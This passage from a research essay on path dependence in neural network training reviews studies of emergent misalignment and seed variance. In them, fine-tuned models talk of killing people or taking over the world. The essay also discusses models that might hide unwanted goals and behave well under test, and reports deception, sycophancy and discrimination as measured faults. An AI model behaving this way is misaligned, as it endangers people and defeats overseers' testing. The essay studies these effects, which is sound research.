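- whether predicting the final model requires working through training stage by stage, because no fixed measure such as simplicity picks it out.

Hebbar and Hubinger accept that the eight could vary independently, and they group them only because they guess that they are correlated. They suggest there may be a "general factor of path dependence" across tasks and architectures.

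The initialization experiments by Das and colleagues count against a simple version of that guess. Switching from SGD at a low learning rate to Adam made the scale of the initial weights matter much less and the seed matter more. The comparison is imperfect because a 25-fold range of scales is not a small change, and much of Adam's seed variance came from the rule for selecting the final model. Still, it shows that sensitivity to the recipe can fall while sensitivity to the seed rises.

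Hebbar and Hubinger also sketch three patterns of training. In the first, a network learns features A and B in either order and ends up the same. In the second, A leads to C and B leads to D, and the network can't have both C and D, so whichever of A and B comes first decides the result. The third matches the second until late in training, when a new component E replaces whichever of C and D the network has. Someone who inspected the network halfway through training could not distinguish the second pattern from the third, even though the early difference is permanent only in the second.

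Hebbar and Hubinger end with two simpler questions: how well does the middle of a run predict its end, and how well does one run predict another with slightly different settings? A single scale from "high" to "low" path dependence assumes that one kind of predictability rises as the other falls. They leave open whether this is true, and Hubinger's talk allows for training processes that are predictable in both ways.

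### A penalty that lasted 100 steps

A disagreement in the comments under the post shows how the term can mislead people who otherwise agree. One commenter wanted betting markets on these questions and would have bet strongly on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures. The commenter said replicability already provides a lot of evidence for this, presumably because researchers who repeat one another's training get similar results.

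Another commenter offered to take the other side of the bet and pointed to a small network that anyone could train on an interactive website. It had two layers, with 500 units in the hidden one, and learned to separate two classes of points. The website allowed users to add an L1 regularizer, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many weights towards zero. The commenter compared the decision boundary, the line at which the network switches from one class to the other, under three schedules:

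1. With no regularizer, training produced one boundary.
2. With the L1 regularizer on throughout, it produced a different boundary.
3. With the regularizer on for about 100 steps and then off, the boundary still bore the mark of the penalty, and it kept its shape for at least 5,000 further steps.

The commenter would least expect the path to matter in a case like this, because the data were simple, the network was far larger than necessary, and each step used the exact gradient instead of a noisy estimate from a batch. The commenter added that replicability could not settle the question, because nearly every random start might lead to the same result even if a simple intervention could lead to a different one that would almost never arise by chance.

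The first commenter replied that the two of them agreed about how training works but understood "path dependence" differently. The first commenter thought it was very probably possible to push training into a different end state on purpose, but wouldn't call that path dependence, because the path basically doesn't matter across the runs that the training process would actually produce.

Another commenter in the thread proposed a compromise, that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. This fits the evidence on seeds better than the original bet. A researcher who repeated McCoy and colleagues' fine-tuning and looked only at the standard score would have called the result replicable and missed the large differences on the shortcut sentences. So "basically no path dependence" is too strong for some behaviours, even in the first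 commenter's sense of the term.

The demonstration only pictures one boundary per schedule and doesn't show the spread across seeds. The earlier model with two weights illustrates how such an effect could last, though. It starts from (0, 0) and is trained to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The loss is half the squared error, plus an L1 penalty of 0.2 · (|w₁| + |w₂|) while the regularizer is on. With the penalty, training settles at (0, 0.45). The table shows what happens if the developer then removes the penalty.

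| Penalty | Final weights | Output on the training example (target 1) | Output on a new input, (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never on | (0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.2 |
| On until the weights settle, then off | (0.02, 0.49) | 1 | −0.43 |
| On throughout | (0, 0.45) | 0.9 | −0.45 |

The first two models both fit the training example perfectly, but if a positive output means "yes", they give opposite answers for the new input. Plain gradient descent always moves w₂ twice as far as w₁, so it never changes 2w₁ − w₂. This quantity starts at 0, the penalty moves it to −0.45, and it stays there after the penalty is removed.

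The two solutions lie on the same line of perfect solutions, with no ridge of high loss between them, so the run that had the penalty has no gradient to move it along that line. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a different mechanism, in which an intervention's effect either fades almost completely or lasts because the intervention pushes the run over a ridge into another cluster. A third mechanism may have been at work in the 500-unit network. If the penalty shrinks both the incoming and outgoing weights of a unit almost to zero, the gradients for both also become tiny, so the unit recovers very slowly. The commenter's demonstration can't distinguish between these explanations.

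### Order, set and chance

The term "path dependence" is also ambiguous in the social sciences, where it describes cases such as the typewriter keyboard, in which early events seem to have fixed a later standard. *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) discusses several claims together: the sequence of events matters, many outcomes are possible, small or accidental events can have large consequences, and some courses of action are almost impossible to reverse. A process could fit one of these claims without fitting the others.

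Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term has become "a trendy way to say that history matters", and distinguishes several meanings. He calls a process path dependent if the order of past events affects what happens next. If only the set of past events matters, he calls it "phat" dependent, an anagram chosen as a reminder that order is irrelevant.

Pólya's urn, the usual illustration of path dependence, depends only on the set of past draws, regardless of their order. If it starts with one red ball and one blue, it always holds four red and two blue after three red draws and one blue. The possible orders are also equally likely. Three reds followed by a blue have a probability of 1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · 1/5, and a blue followed by three reds has a probability of 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4 · 3/5, both of which equal 1/20. Early luck has a lasting influence on the urn, but only through the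 number of draws of each colour.

Order does matter in another of Page's urns, where the number of added balls doubles with each draw. Drawing red then blue leaves two red balls and three blue, while drawing blue then red leaves three red and two blue.

The two-weight model's final weights depended on the order of the examples when it trained on one after the other. If it alternates between them until it fits both, it ends at (0.5, 0.25) in either order, so only the set of examples matters. In larger systems, order seems to matter most when the stages stay separate. Political institutions may work similarly. *When Order Affects Performance* (Bednar and Page, 2018) argues that people carry behaviour from existing institutions into new ones, so a new institution's performance can depend on its predecessors.

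Page distinguishes outcome dependence, where past events affect what happens in some period, from equilibrium dependence, where they affect where the process eventually settles. An urn in which each draw adds a ball of the *opposite* colour has only outcome dependence, because each draw affects the odds of the next but the share of red approaches one half in every run. Similarly, when the two-weight model alternates between examples, their order affects its weights during training but not where they settle. A developer who stops training early may therefore find an effect of order that more training would have removed.

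Page also asks what would happen if history ran again. Electric, steam and petrol cars all had increasing returns, meaning each became more attractive as more people used it. Petrol cars had the largest returns, since drivers could carry fuel in a can and most Americans lived outside the cities. He expects petrol would win almost all of a million reruns and concludes that there was probably no path dependence. The first commenter reasoned about neural networks in much the same way.

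A slightly modified version of one of Page's urns shows how both commenters could be right. A person repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back until the same colour comes up three times in a row, then removes every ball of the other colour, which fixes the result. If the urn starts with 99 red balls and one blue, random draws lead to blue in only about three runs in a million. But if the person deliberately picks the blue ball for the first three draws, every later draw is blue. Someone who only reran the random process would probably conclude that it always ends in red, although three deliberate draws are enough to produce blue.

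### Three definitions

As before, let G be a measured property of the final model, c the recipe, and ξ the training noise. The exchange and the two 2022 texts contain three definitions of path dependence.

In the broad sense, which is Hebbar and Hubinger's definition, training is path dependent if G is sensitive to details of the training process, whether random or chosen. This definition covers both terms in the law of total variance, the variation between recipes and the variation within them.

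The first commenter meant path dependence in the narrow sense, in which training is path dependent if G differs across the runs that one fixed recipe would actually produce. This can be measured by the within-recipe variance, Var[G | c], or by the share of runs that end in each of several clusters.

The third definition is a route test, which makes the L1 demonstration into a general procedure. The developer trains with an altered recipe c′ for k steps, returns to c for the rest of the run, and asks whether the temporary intervention has left a lasting trace:

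trace = E[G | c′ for the first k steps, then c] − E[G | c throughout]

E is the average over runs with different noise. In the demonstration, c′ is c plus the L1 penalty, and k is about 100. If the trace isn't zero, the effect must have passed through the network's state at step k, because the recipes are identical after that step. This inference doesn't hold for a permanent change, which still acts on the weights at the last step.

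Suppose that each of the following changes alters the final model. The table shows whether that would count as path dependence under each definition.

| Change | Broad sense | Narrow sense | Route test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | Yes | Yes | Only if the runs share their noise after some step |
| Shuffled order | Yes | Yes, if the recipe leaves the order to chance | Only if the runs share their order after some step |
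| Temporary regularizer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permanent regularizer | Yes, if it counts as a detail | No | No |
| New optimizer | Yes, if it counts as a detail | No | No, unless the developer switches back |
| New data | Doubtful | No | No, unless only an early part differs |
| Reordered stages | Yes | No | Only if the same final stage follows both orders |

It is doubtful that new data counts as path dependence in the broad sense, because even if path dependence is low, the data should determine the solution. A model that learned French because its developer gave it French text is no evidence against low path dependence. Reordered stages are a clear case of dependence on order, as Page defines it, but they don't fit the route test as they stand. If one run ends with stage B and the other with stage A, the difference may just reflect which stage came last. Ending both runs with the same stage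 C would show whether the original order still affected the result.

Sensitivity to a design choice counts as path dependence in the broad sense if the choice is a "detail", but never in the narrow sense. Under the route test, it counts when the choice affects the final model by changing what happens earlier in the run.

### The broad sense needs a limit on "details"

If any change to the recipe counts as a detail, every useful training process is path dependent, because developers couldn't improve a process that gave the same result whatever they did. The broad sense of path dependence then includes cases where the path plainly has no influence.

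The two-weight model provides one if it uses weight decay throughout training. Weight decay of strength μ adds the penalty ½μ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. Exactly one pair of weights then minimizes the loss, and gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches it from any starting point. This pair is approximately (0.2, 0.4) with μ = 0.01 and (0.1, 0.2) with μ = 5. The outcome depends on μ, which is a design choice, but not on anything that happens during training.

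The choice of optimizer can be a similar case. Gradient descent and the sign-based method reach different solutions to the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 1, but we can predict each solution from a fixed rule without following the steps. Gradient descent, for example, reaches the solution closest to its starting point. This predictability looks like *low* path dependence by the last item on Hebbar and Hubinger's list.

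Limiting the definition to small changes helps only if "small" is defined. Replacing the optimizer takes a single line of code but can lead to a different kind of solution. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine two laboratories that train language models with broadly the same architecture and approach but different implementation details. Their example suggests a better rule, which would count a change as small if two competent teams following the same published description might differ on it. Changes to the shuffling method or numerical precision would qualify if the description omits them, but a new optimizer would not. The drawback is that the same training process would count as less path dependent if its description were more detailed.

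Another rule would be to count only changes that leave the training loss and the usual benchmark scores unchanged. This would focus attention on differences a developer is likely to miss. But researchers could apply the rule only after training, and a drastic change could count as small if it preserved the loss and scores.

### The narrow sense depends on what the recipe leaves open

The narrow sense is easier to measure, since a recipe and a random number generator define a specific population of runs. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses the term this way. It claims that fine-tuning the largest language models of its time was probably path dependent, so that different seeds and initializations would affect their performance and behaviour. Among smaller models, fine-tuned models had similar mechanisms when pretraining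 had come closer to convergence (the point where further training changes little), but not when it had stopped well short. Pretraining of the largest models stopped very far from convergence, so the post predicts that they would resemble the second group.

This is an argument by analogy, and the BERT results of Kwok and colleagues complicate it, because heavier pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. A model's distance from convergence may therefore be a poor predictor of how much its fine-tuning runs will differ.

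The most obvious weakness of the narrow sense is that it leaves out outcomes that are reachable but rare, as the urn with 99 red balls illustrates. A less obvious weakness is that a developer can reduce narrow path dependence to zero without changing how training works. If the recipe specifies the starting weights, the order of the data and every rounding operation, it can produce only one model, but training is still as sensitive to a tiny disturbance as before.

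Seed variance also need not come from early events in training. Page describes a "forgetting" urn in which each added ball stays for only a limited number of draws, so its behaviour depends on recent draws and its early history has no direct influence. Similarly, a network that still has a high learning rate at the end of training can differ from run to run because of the last few batches. Changing the seed would produce a spread in both cases, so it cannot by itself show whether early events matter.

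If a behaviour varies across runs, that is enough to establish narrow path dependence for that behaviour. But another commenter under Hebbar and Hubinger's post pointed out that establishing its absence in general would require showing that the models are equivalent on practically all inputs. The commenter doubted that there is one answer for all of machine learning and preferred to ask about particular training processes. Hubinger agreed and suggested treating the degree of path dependence as something developers could try to change.

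### The route test needs a rule for what stays fixed

"The rest of training is the same" can mean that the runs receive identical noise after step k, or that they follow the same recipe with fresh noise. With identical noise, the test is often too sensitive. If a meaningless disturbance at the start is enough to change the final network, as Kwok and colleagues found, a temporary regularizer will almost certainly change it too. We therefore couldn't attribute the change to anything specific to regularizers.

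Page also distinguishes sensitivity to initial conditions from early path dependence. The first occurs in deterministic systems, where a small difference at the start changes the whole trajectory. In the second, random early events shift the probabilities of later outcomes without fixing them. The formula for the trace averages over noise, so it tests for a shift in probabilities. The average would change if a regularizer made the network more likely to adopt a certain rule, but not if a disturbance only scrambled which test images each network got wrong. The average can also stay the same when an intervention pushes half the runs one way and half the other, so the full distributions are worth comparing too.

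Several more details have to stay fixed before a trace means much:

- **The length of training.** If the intervention slows learning, the altered run may just be behind. Comparing the runs at equal loss, or training both for much longer, would help to rule this out.
- **The learning-rate schedule.** Both runs should return to the common recipe at the same point in the schedule, since a network becomes less sensitive as training goes on.
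- **The optimizer's memory.** Adam and momentum methods keep running averages of past gradients. The developer has to decide whether to reset them when the intervention ends. If not, they can carry some of the trace alongside the weights.
- **The source of the data.** In reinforcement learning, the altered agent will go on to collect different experience even under identical rules. Whether this counts as part of the trace depends on whether the question concerns the learning algorithm alone or the whole process, including the feedback.

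It is harder to decide how long a trace must survive to count as lasting. In the two-weight model, the temporary L1 penalty changed 2w₁ − w₂ permanently because the later training had no weight decay. If that later training had a decay of μ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, the difference between the runs with and without the penalty would shrink by 0.1 per cent per step. Half of it would remain after about 700 steps, and less than 1 per cent after 5,000. So whether a developer reported a lasting trace would depend on whether they stopped after 200 steps or 5,000.

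The ergodic theorem, a standard result, generalizes this point. As Page states it, the starting point of a process doesn't affect its long-run behavior if the process has a finite number of states, follows fixed rules and can get from any state to any other. Training meets the first condition because a digital computer can represent only finitely many values for each weight. But the learning-rate schedule changes the rules during training. Even without a schedule, there are so many possible states that the long run would be irrelevant, a possibility Page also raises. The practical standard is whether the trace lasts until the planned end of training.

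Some earlier experiments come close to a route test by this standard. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on six sets of facts in order, then on a mixture of them, and the original order remained faintly detectable in the model's activations. In the experiment with material about music, the effect appeared in behaviour: models with early exposure retained more, even though both models in each pair went through the same later stages. However, that intervention changed which data the models saw early as well as the order.

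Das and colleagues changed only the scale of the initial weights, which amounts to an intervention before the first training step. The resulting difference in test accuracy was large under SGD with a low learning rate, much smaller under Adam, and absent under the tuned recipe at the two scales they compared. Whether the effect of the initial difference lasted therefore depended on the training that followed, so a test for path dependence under one recipe can't establish whether the effect would last under another.

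## Which source matters more for alignment-relevant traits?

Most of the experiments so far measured loss, accuracy or performance on small puzzles. Developers will also want to know what influences traits such as deceptiveness or willingness to cause harm. The most thorough evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task leads to harmful behaviour in many other contexts.

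Betley and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write code with security flaws. When they asked it unrelated questions, its answers sometimes included talk of killing people or taking over the world, although the training data contained nothing like this.

### Twelve models and two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to twelve open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds (100 and 200).

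Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 continued with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

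The measure of emergent misalignment is

Δ = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

A positive Δ means that insecure code reduced alignment more than harmless data did. The subtraction matters because fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model somewhat less aligned. The table lists the five models with a statistically significant positive Δ on at least one seed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally aligned.

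| Model | Weights (billions) | Δ, seed 100 | Δ, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |

Two models were therefore misaligned on both seeds and three on only one. Six showed no significant misalignment on either seed. Llama-3.1-8B showed none on the only seed available, as it has no result for seed 200. It is the extra model in the paper's summary table, which has seven unaffected models where the text has six.

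These labels make the seed look more decisive than it was. Llama-3.1-70B counts as unaffected on seed 100 because its p-value was 0.051, just above the 0.05 cut-off. The effect sizes are more informative. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on insecure instead of secure code lowered the alignment score by an average of 3.7 points, and this effect differed by 1.4 points between the two seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, the average drop was 1.5 points and the difference between seeds was 1.1 points. The choice of data mattered more than the seed in both models, but only slightly more in Llama-3.1-70B.

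The choice of starting model also mattered. Among the eleven models with results for both seeds, differences between models account for about 82 per cent of the variance in Δ and differences between seeds for 18 per cent, based on the law of total variance with a correction for the small number of seeds. Without DeepSeek-V3.1, the models' share falls to 70 per cent. These shares apply only to this set of models, and the seeds' share includes some measurement error.

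Two seeds are very few for estimating seed variance. If results follow a bell curve, the estimate has a standard error of about 141 per cent of the true variance. Labels based on two runs are also unreliable. If a model became misaligned on exactly half of all possible seeds, both runs would show misalignment a quarter of the time and neither would a quarter of the time, so half of all such experiments would not reveal that the outcome depends on the seed.

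All five models in the table also had a larger Δ on seed 200. Five coin tosses all come up the same one time in 16, so this may be chance. But if each seed gave every model the same order of examples, the order from seed 200 may have been more harmful. We would then learn less about training noise from the ten results than from ten independent runs.

Larger models tended to be more susceptible. The correlation between size and Δ was 0.67, and only models with more than 200 billion weights were misaligned on both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation could be due to the few largest models, and that size is hard to separate from model family in such a small sample.

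### When the misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. For each run, they found the last copy whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of its secure-code counterpart, and measured how much of the insecure-coding skill it had learned. They did the same for truthfulness, measured with the standard test TruthfulQA. The table shows the step at which each of these copies was saved, out of 40, with the share of the skill learned by then in brackets.

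| Model | Seed | Alignment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 (93.3%) | 12 (99.7%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 (100%) | 8 (100%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 (96.6%) | No significant decline |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 (75.1%) | 36 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100 | No significant decline | 12 (0.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 (87.2%) | 32 (93.2%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 100 | No significant decline | 20 (100%) |
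| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 (98.5%) | 3 (5.9%) |

Across the seven runs with misalignment (the six above and one of Qwen3-30B-Base), the last safe copy had learned 93 per cent of the skill on average, so stopping early usually sacrificed little of it. But the right moment to stop depended on the seed. If a developer had found step 24 to be safe for Qwen3-235B on seed 100 and reused that number on seed 200, training would have continued 12 steps too long. Developers therefore have to test alignment during each run to stop before misalignment appears.

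The seed also affected whether Llama-3.1-70B learned the coding skill before it became less truthful. With one seed, it learned most of the skill first. With the other, it became less truthful before it had learned any of the skill. Early stopping could therefore preserve truthfulness while keeping most of the skill only with the first seed.

These copies are "safe" only in the sense that a test with 720 completions per model found no significant difference. A larger test might have found one earlier. The procedure also works backwards from the end of training and accepts the first copy that passes, so a borderline model has several chances to pass by luck.

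OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate copies of models fine-tuned through its service, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead reduced the learning rate for GPT-4o to 0.03 times the default. The gap in alignment between the secure and insecure versions fell 76.5 per cent, from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7 per cent of its task performance. They tried only one lower rate, so a better setting may exist.

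Neither remedy is likely to work equally well for all data. When the researchers fine-tuned the twelve open models on reckless medical advice, every model became misaligned before completing 90 per cent of the eventual fall in its training loss. On average, misalignment appeared after only 39 per cent of the fall. This is less surprising than the result for code, because the medical advice and the test sentences both concern people's safety.

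### The route to a given loss

A lower learning rate might reduce misalignment by leading to a different solution or just by slowing training down. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to find a different solution by changing the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice for about 300 steps. Depending on the run, the learning rate declined smoothly, declined and restarted, or rose and fell in cycles, and the warm-up lasted 5, 30 or 80 steps.

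They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. A large gap in alignment between the two would suggest that the better-aligned run had found a different solution. With only 24 questions, the largest gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100. It shrank to about 4 points with 200 general questions, and to about 2 points or less with 320 questions about harm. The large gap was probably an accident of the small question set.

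Training loss predicted alignment much better than the schedule did. On the 320 questions, the correlation between loss and alignment was 0.84, so the runs that fitted the harmful advice best tended to be the most misaligned. On the 200 general questions, the correlation was weaker, at 0.51.

These results are compatible with those of Schreiber and Goldstein. On a graph of misalignment against training loss, stopping early leaves the model at a point with higher loss and lower misalignment, while a different schedule moves the model along the same curve at a different speed. How far training went therefore mattered in both studies, but the schedule used to reach a given loss made little difference, at least among those that Zhang and colleagues tried.

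A model can learn nearly the whole task while still at an early point on the curve, possibly because a test of skill reaches its maximum before the loss reaches its minimum. For example, if a model gives the insecure version of a line a probability of 60 per cent, that version is already the most likely choice, and the loss on it is 0.51. Raising the probability to 95 per cent reduces the loss to 0.05 but doesn't change which version is most likely. Further training of this kind improves the fit without adding much skill, and in most of the insecure-code runs, misalignment appeared during this stage.

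The GPT-4o result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, because Schreiber and Goldstein had no loss curve for the model and couldn't compare the two learning rates at equal loss.

With seed 100, Qwen3-235B was safe after learning 96.6 per cent of the task, but with seed 200 it was safe only up to 75.1 per cent. If task progress is a fair proxy for loss, noise changed the relation between learning and misalignment in a way that the learning-rate schedules did not. However, the two studies used different models, data and tests, and the significance cut-off may exaggerate the difference between the seeds.

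Zhang and colleagues also tested a narrow range of training routes. They compared schedules on one model and one dataset and don't report the number of seeds, and the loss curves of their cyclical runs were very similar whenever the runs shared a learning rate. Changing the optimizer would be a stronger test, because optimizers can reach different solutions at the same training loss. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their runs reached one solution or several that were all misaligned.

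### An effect of history that disappeared

If misalignment depends mainly on how far training has gone, further training on good data should reverse it, and returning to bad data should bring it back. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They wrote a safe answer to match each of 6,000 answers giving risky financial advice. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on this data in three phases, in either bad-good-bad or good-bad-good order.

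At first, the model's training history seemed to matter a great deal. After the researchers trained the model on risky advice, about 40 safe examples were enough to realign it. It then stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again, as if the safe examples had made it resistant to it.

The immunity turned out to depend on answer length. The safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened the safe answers to a similar length while keeping their meaning, they could misalign the model again after realigning it. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They don't establish why length had this effect. Possibly each safe example counted for more in training because longer answers provide more text to learn from.

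The first version of the experiment therefore changed two design choices at once, the content and length of the answers. Running more seeds would not have revealed this problem, and the same may have been true of Chan's curriculum experiment.

The corrected result also warrants caution. Rao and colleagues don't say how many seeds they used, and they measured misalignment with only eight questions, sampling 50 answers to each. Zhang and colleagues found that scores from 24 questions were unreliable even with 100 answers each. So the experiment rules out the dramatic immunity, but it could have missed a weaker effect of history.

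### Design choices meant to improve traits

In emergent misalignment, the broad trait is a side effect. Several groups have instead changed the training recipe to produce better traits, starting with pretraining.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems in difficult situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

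Each test question described a situation and offered the model two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The researchers had written documents to match only some of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
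| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including on questions they did not cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to other questions.

All the models then received the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When the test prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. So the early difference lasted through a shared later stage, as the route test requires. But the effect of training on text about misaligned AI reversed, and that model ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues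 suggest that learning about the bad behaviour early may have made it easier for later training to remove.

The good examples worked even when they came only at the end of pretraining. After the later training, a model that had received them throughout pretraining had a misalignment rate of 13.2 per cent. A model that had received them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, with about a tenth as many invented documents, had a rate of 15.2 per cent.

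Tice and colleagues trained each recipe only once, because a run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Their error bars reflect eight ways of presenting the questions and don't include variation between seeds. They cite evidence that language model training is stable across seeds, but much of it concerns loss and general benchmarks. In McCoy and colleagues' BERT experiment, such measures were stable while a narrow behaviour varied enormously. Even so, a drop from 45 to 9 per cent would be a very large effect for the seed alone to produce, and the models that received the good examples late also improved. The evidence that the bad examples caused the 6-point increase is much weaker.

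The later training did not include reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether the benefit would survive the longer training that companies now use. The researchers also report that their pretraining did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

A method that needs far fewer resources works during fine-tuning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each harmful training example and left it out when they tested the model. This almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three kinds of data: insecure code, cheating on tasks to obtain a reward, and statements of unpopular taste in art and music. The models still learned the specific behaviour in each dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20 per cent to 3 per cent.

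Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. The formula for the standard loss shows how this could work. If the model gives the next token in the training text a probability p, the gradient raises that token's score in proportion to

1 − p

Suppose a harmful token has a probability of 5 per cent without the instruction and 90 per cent with it. The instruction reduces the push towards that token from 0.95 to 0.10, so most of the pressure to become more harmful disappears. In line with this, a similar instruction that didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't have this benefit.

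Inoculation also shows that the amount of training on a set of harmful answers does not determine how misaligned the model becomes. Changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but adding one sentence to the examples changed what the model learned from the same answers. Small changes in wording could matter too. With insecure code, instructions that mentioned malice worked better than those that only mentioned being evil.

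The main text of *Inoculation Prompting* gives no seed count, and it tests the effect's robustness by changing the prompt, not by training further. The effect was fragile under that test, since a prompt about writing code could bring the misalignment back in models that had learned to write insecure code, even though the prompt contained no instruction to behave badly.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a similar test on their early-stopped models. Given prompts such as an instruction to be evil, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 52 to 53 per cent for the fully trained version and 21 to 27 per cent for the version trained on secure code. Most of the misalignment was therefore already present in the early-stopped version and appeared under the right prompt. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much more like its secure-code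 counterpart, so early stopping seems to have prevented most of the misalignment in that model.

AI agents can also search for recipes like these. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the faults while largely preserving general ability. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers did worse when each had up to eight hours to devise a method in a single attempt.

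Success on larger models is good evidence that the improvement came from the recipe and not from a lucky run, because those models were trained separately. It doesn't show whether the improvement lasts. Testing that would require training the improved models on something else and measuring the faults again. A search over many recipes also tends to select ones that had lucky seeds, so researchers should retrain with the winning recipe on new seeds before estimating how much it helps.

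In these studies, design choices generally affected traits more than the seed did, but few of the studies measured the seed's effect. That effect was clearest when a model was near a threshold, as with the three models that became misaligned on only one seed.

### From traits to goals

All of these experiments measured traits. A trait score is the frequency or average rating of certain outputs, given certain prompts and a certain judge. Researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in similar situations. To attribute a goal to the model, they would also have to explain why it chooses those actions and predict what it will do when reaching the same goal requires different actions.

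Models with different goals can get the same score on an alignment test. A model might choose the aligned action because it aims at what its developers want, because it imitates the assistants in its training text, or because it has some other goal and behaves well while it is being tested. Tice and colleagues mention the last possibility. They leave to future work whether better pretraining would make a model less likely to acquire an unwanted goal early in post-training and then hide it, noting that "goal formation in LLMs remains understudied".

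In their own test, which they say measures propensities rather than execution, the model chooses between two described actions. It never has to carry out the plan it picks, notice an obstacle or find a way round it. The sentence completions in Schreiber and Goldstein's test have a similar limitation. A completion that threatens someone with a gun could reflect something the model would act on, or it could just continue a story about a violent person. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving the coin gave some evidence about what the agent was pursuing. None of the experiments on emergent misalignment described here includes a comparable test.

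The scores also depend on details that should have little effect on a model with a stable harmful goal. Zhang and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on insecure code scored an average of 83 out of 100 for harmlessness when the user said they felt bored, but almost 100 when the same question asked for an answer in JSON, a format for structured data. The model may have learned to associate certain kinds of prompt with certain kinds of answer, which would explain this pattern at least as well as a harmful goal pursued inconsistently.

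Different traits don't always change together. In Schreiber and Goldstein's code experiment, 15 runs became significantly less aligned or less truthful, but only five became both. If a single new goal caused all the changes, we would expect more overlap, although the significance cut-offs may hide some of it.

A good score covers only the situations in the test. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on acceptable answers, such as advice on selecting farm animals by sex for breeding. They then asked the models questions about equal treatment of men and women. The models gave misaligned answers to 0.6 to 3.4 per cent of these questions before fine-tuning and 29 to 51 per cent afterwards. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers less than 2 per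 cent of the time. A developer could therefore measure several traits, find nothing wrong and still release a model that discriminates. The models may have applied a pattern learned in one context to another, without having a goal of discriminating.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a model with three billion weights, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, by how much each contributed to an internal pattern associated with misaligned answers. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models.

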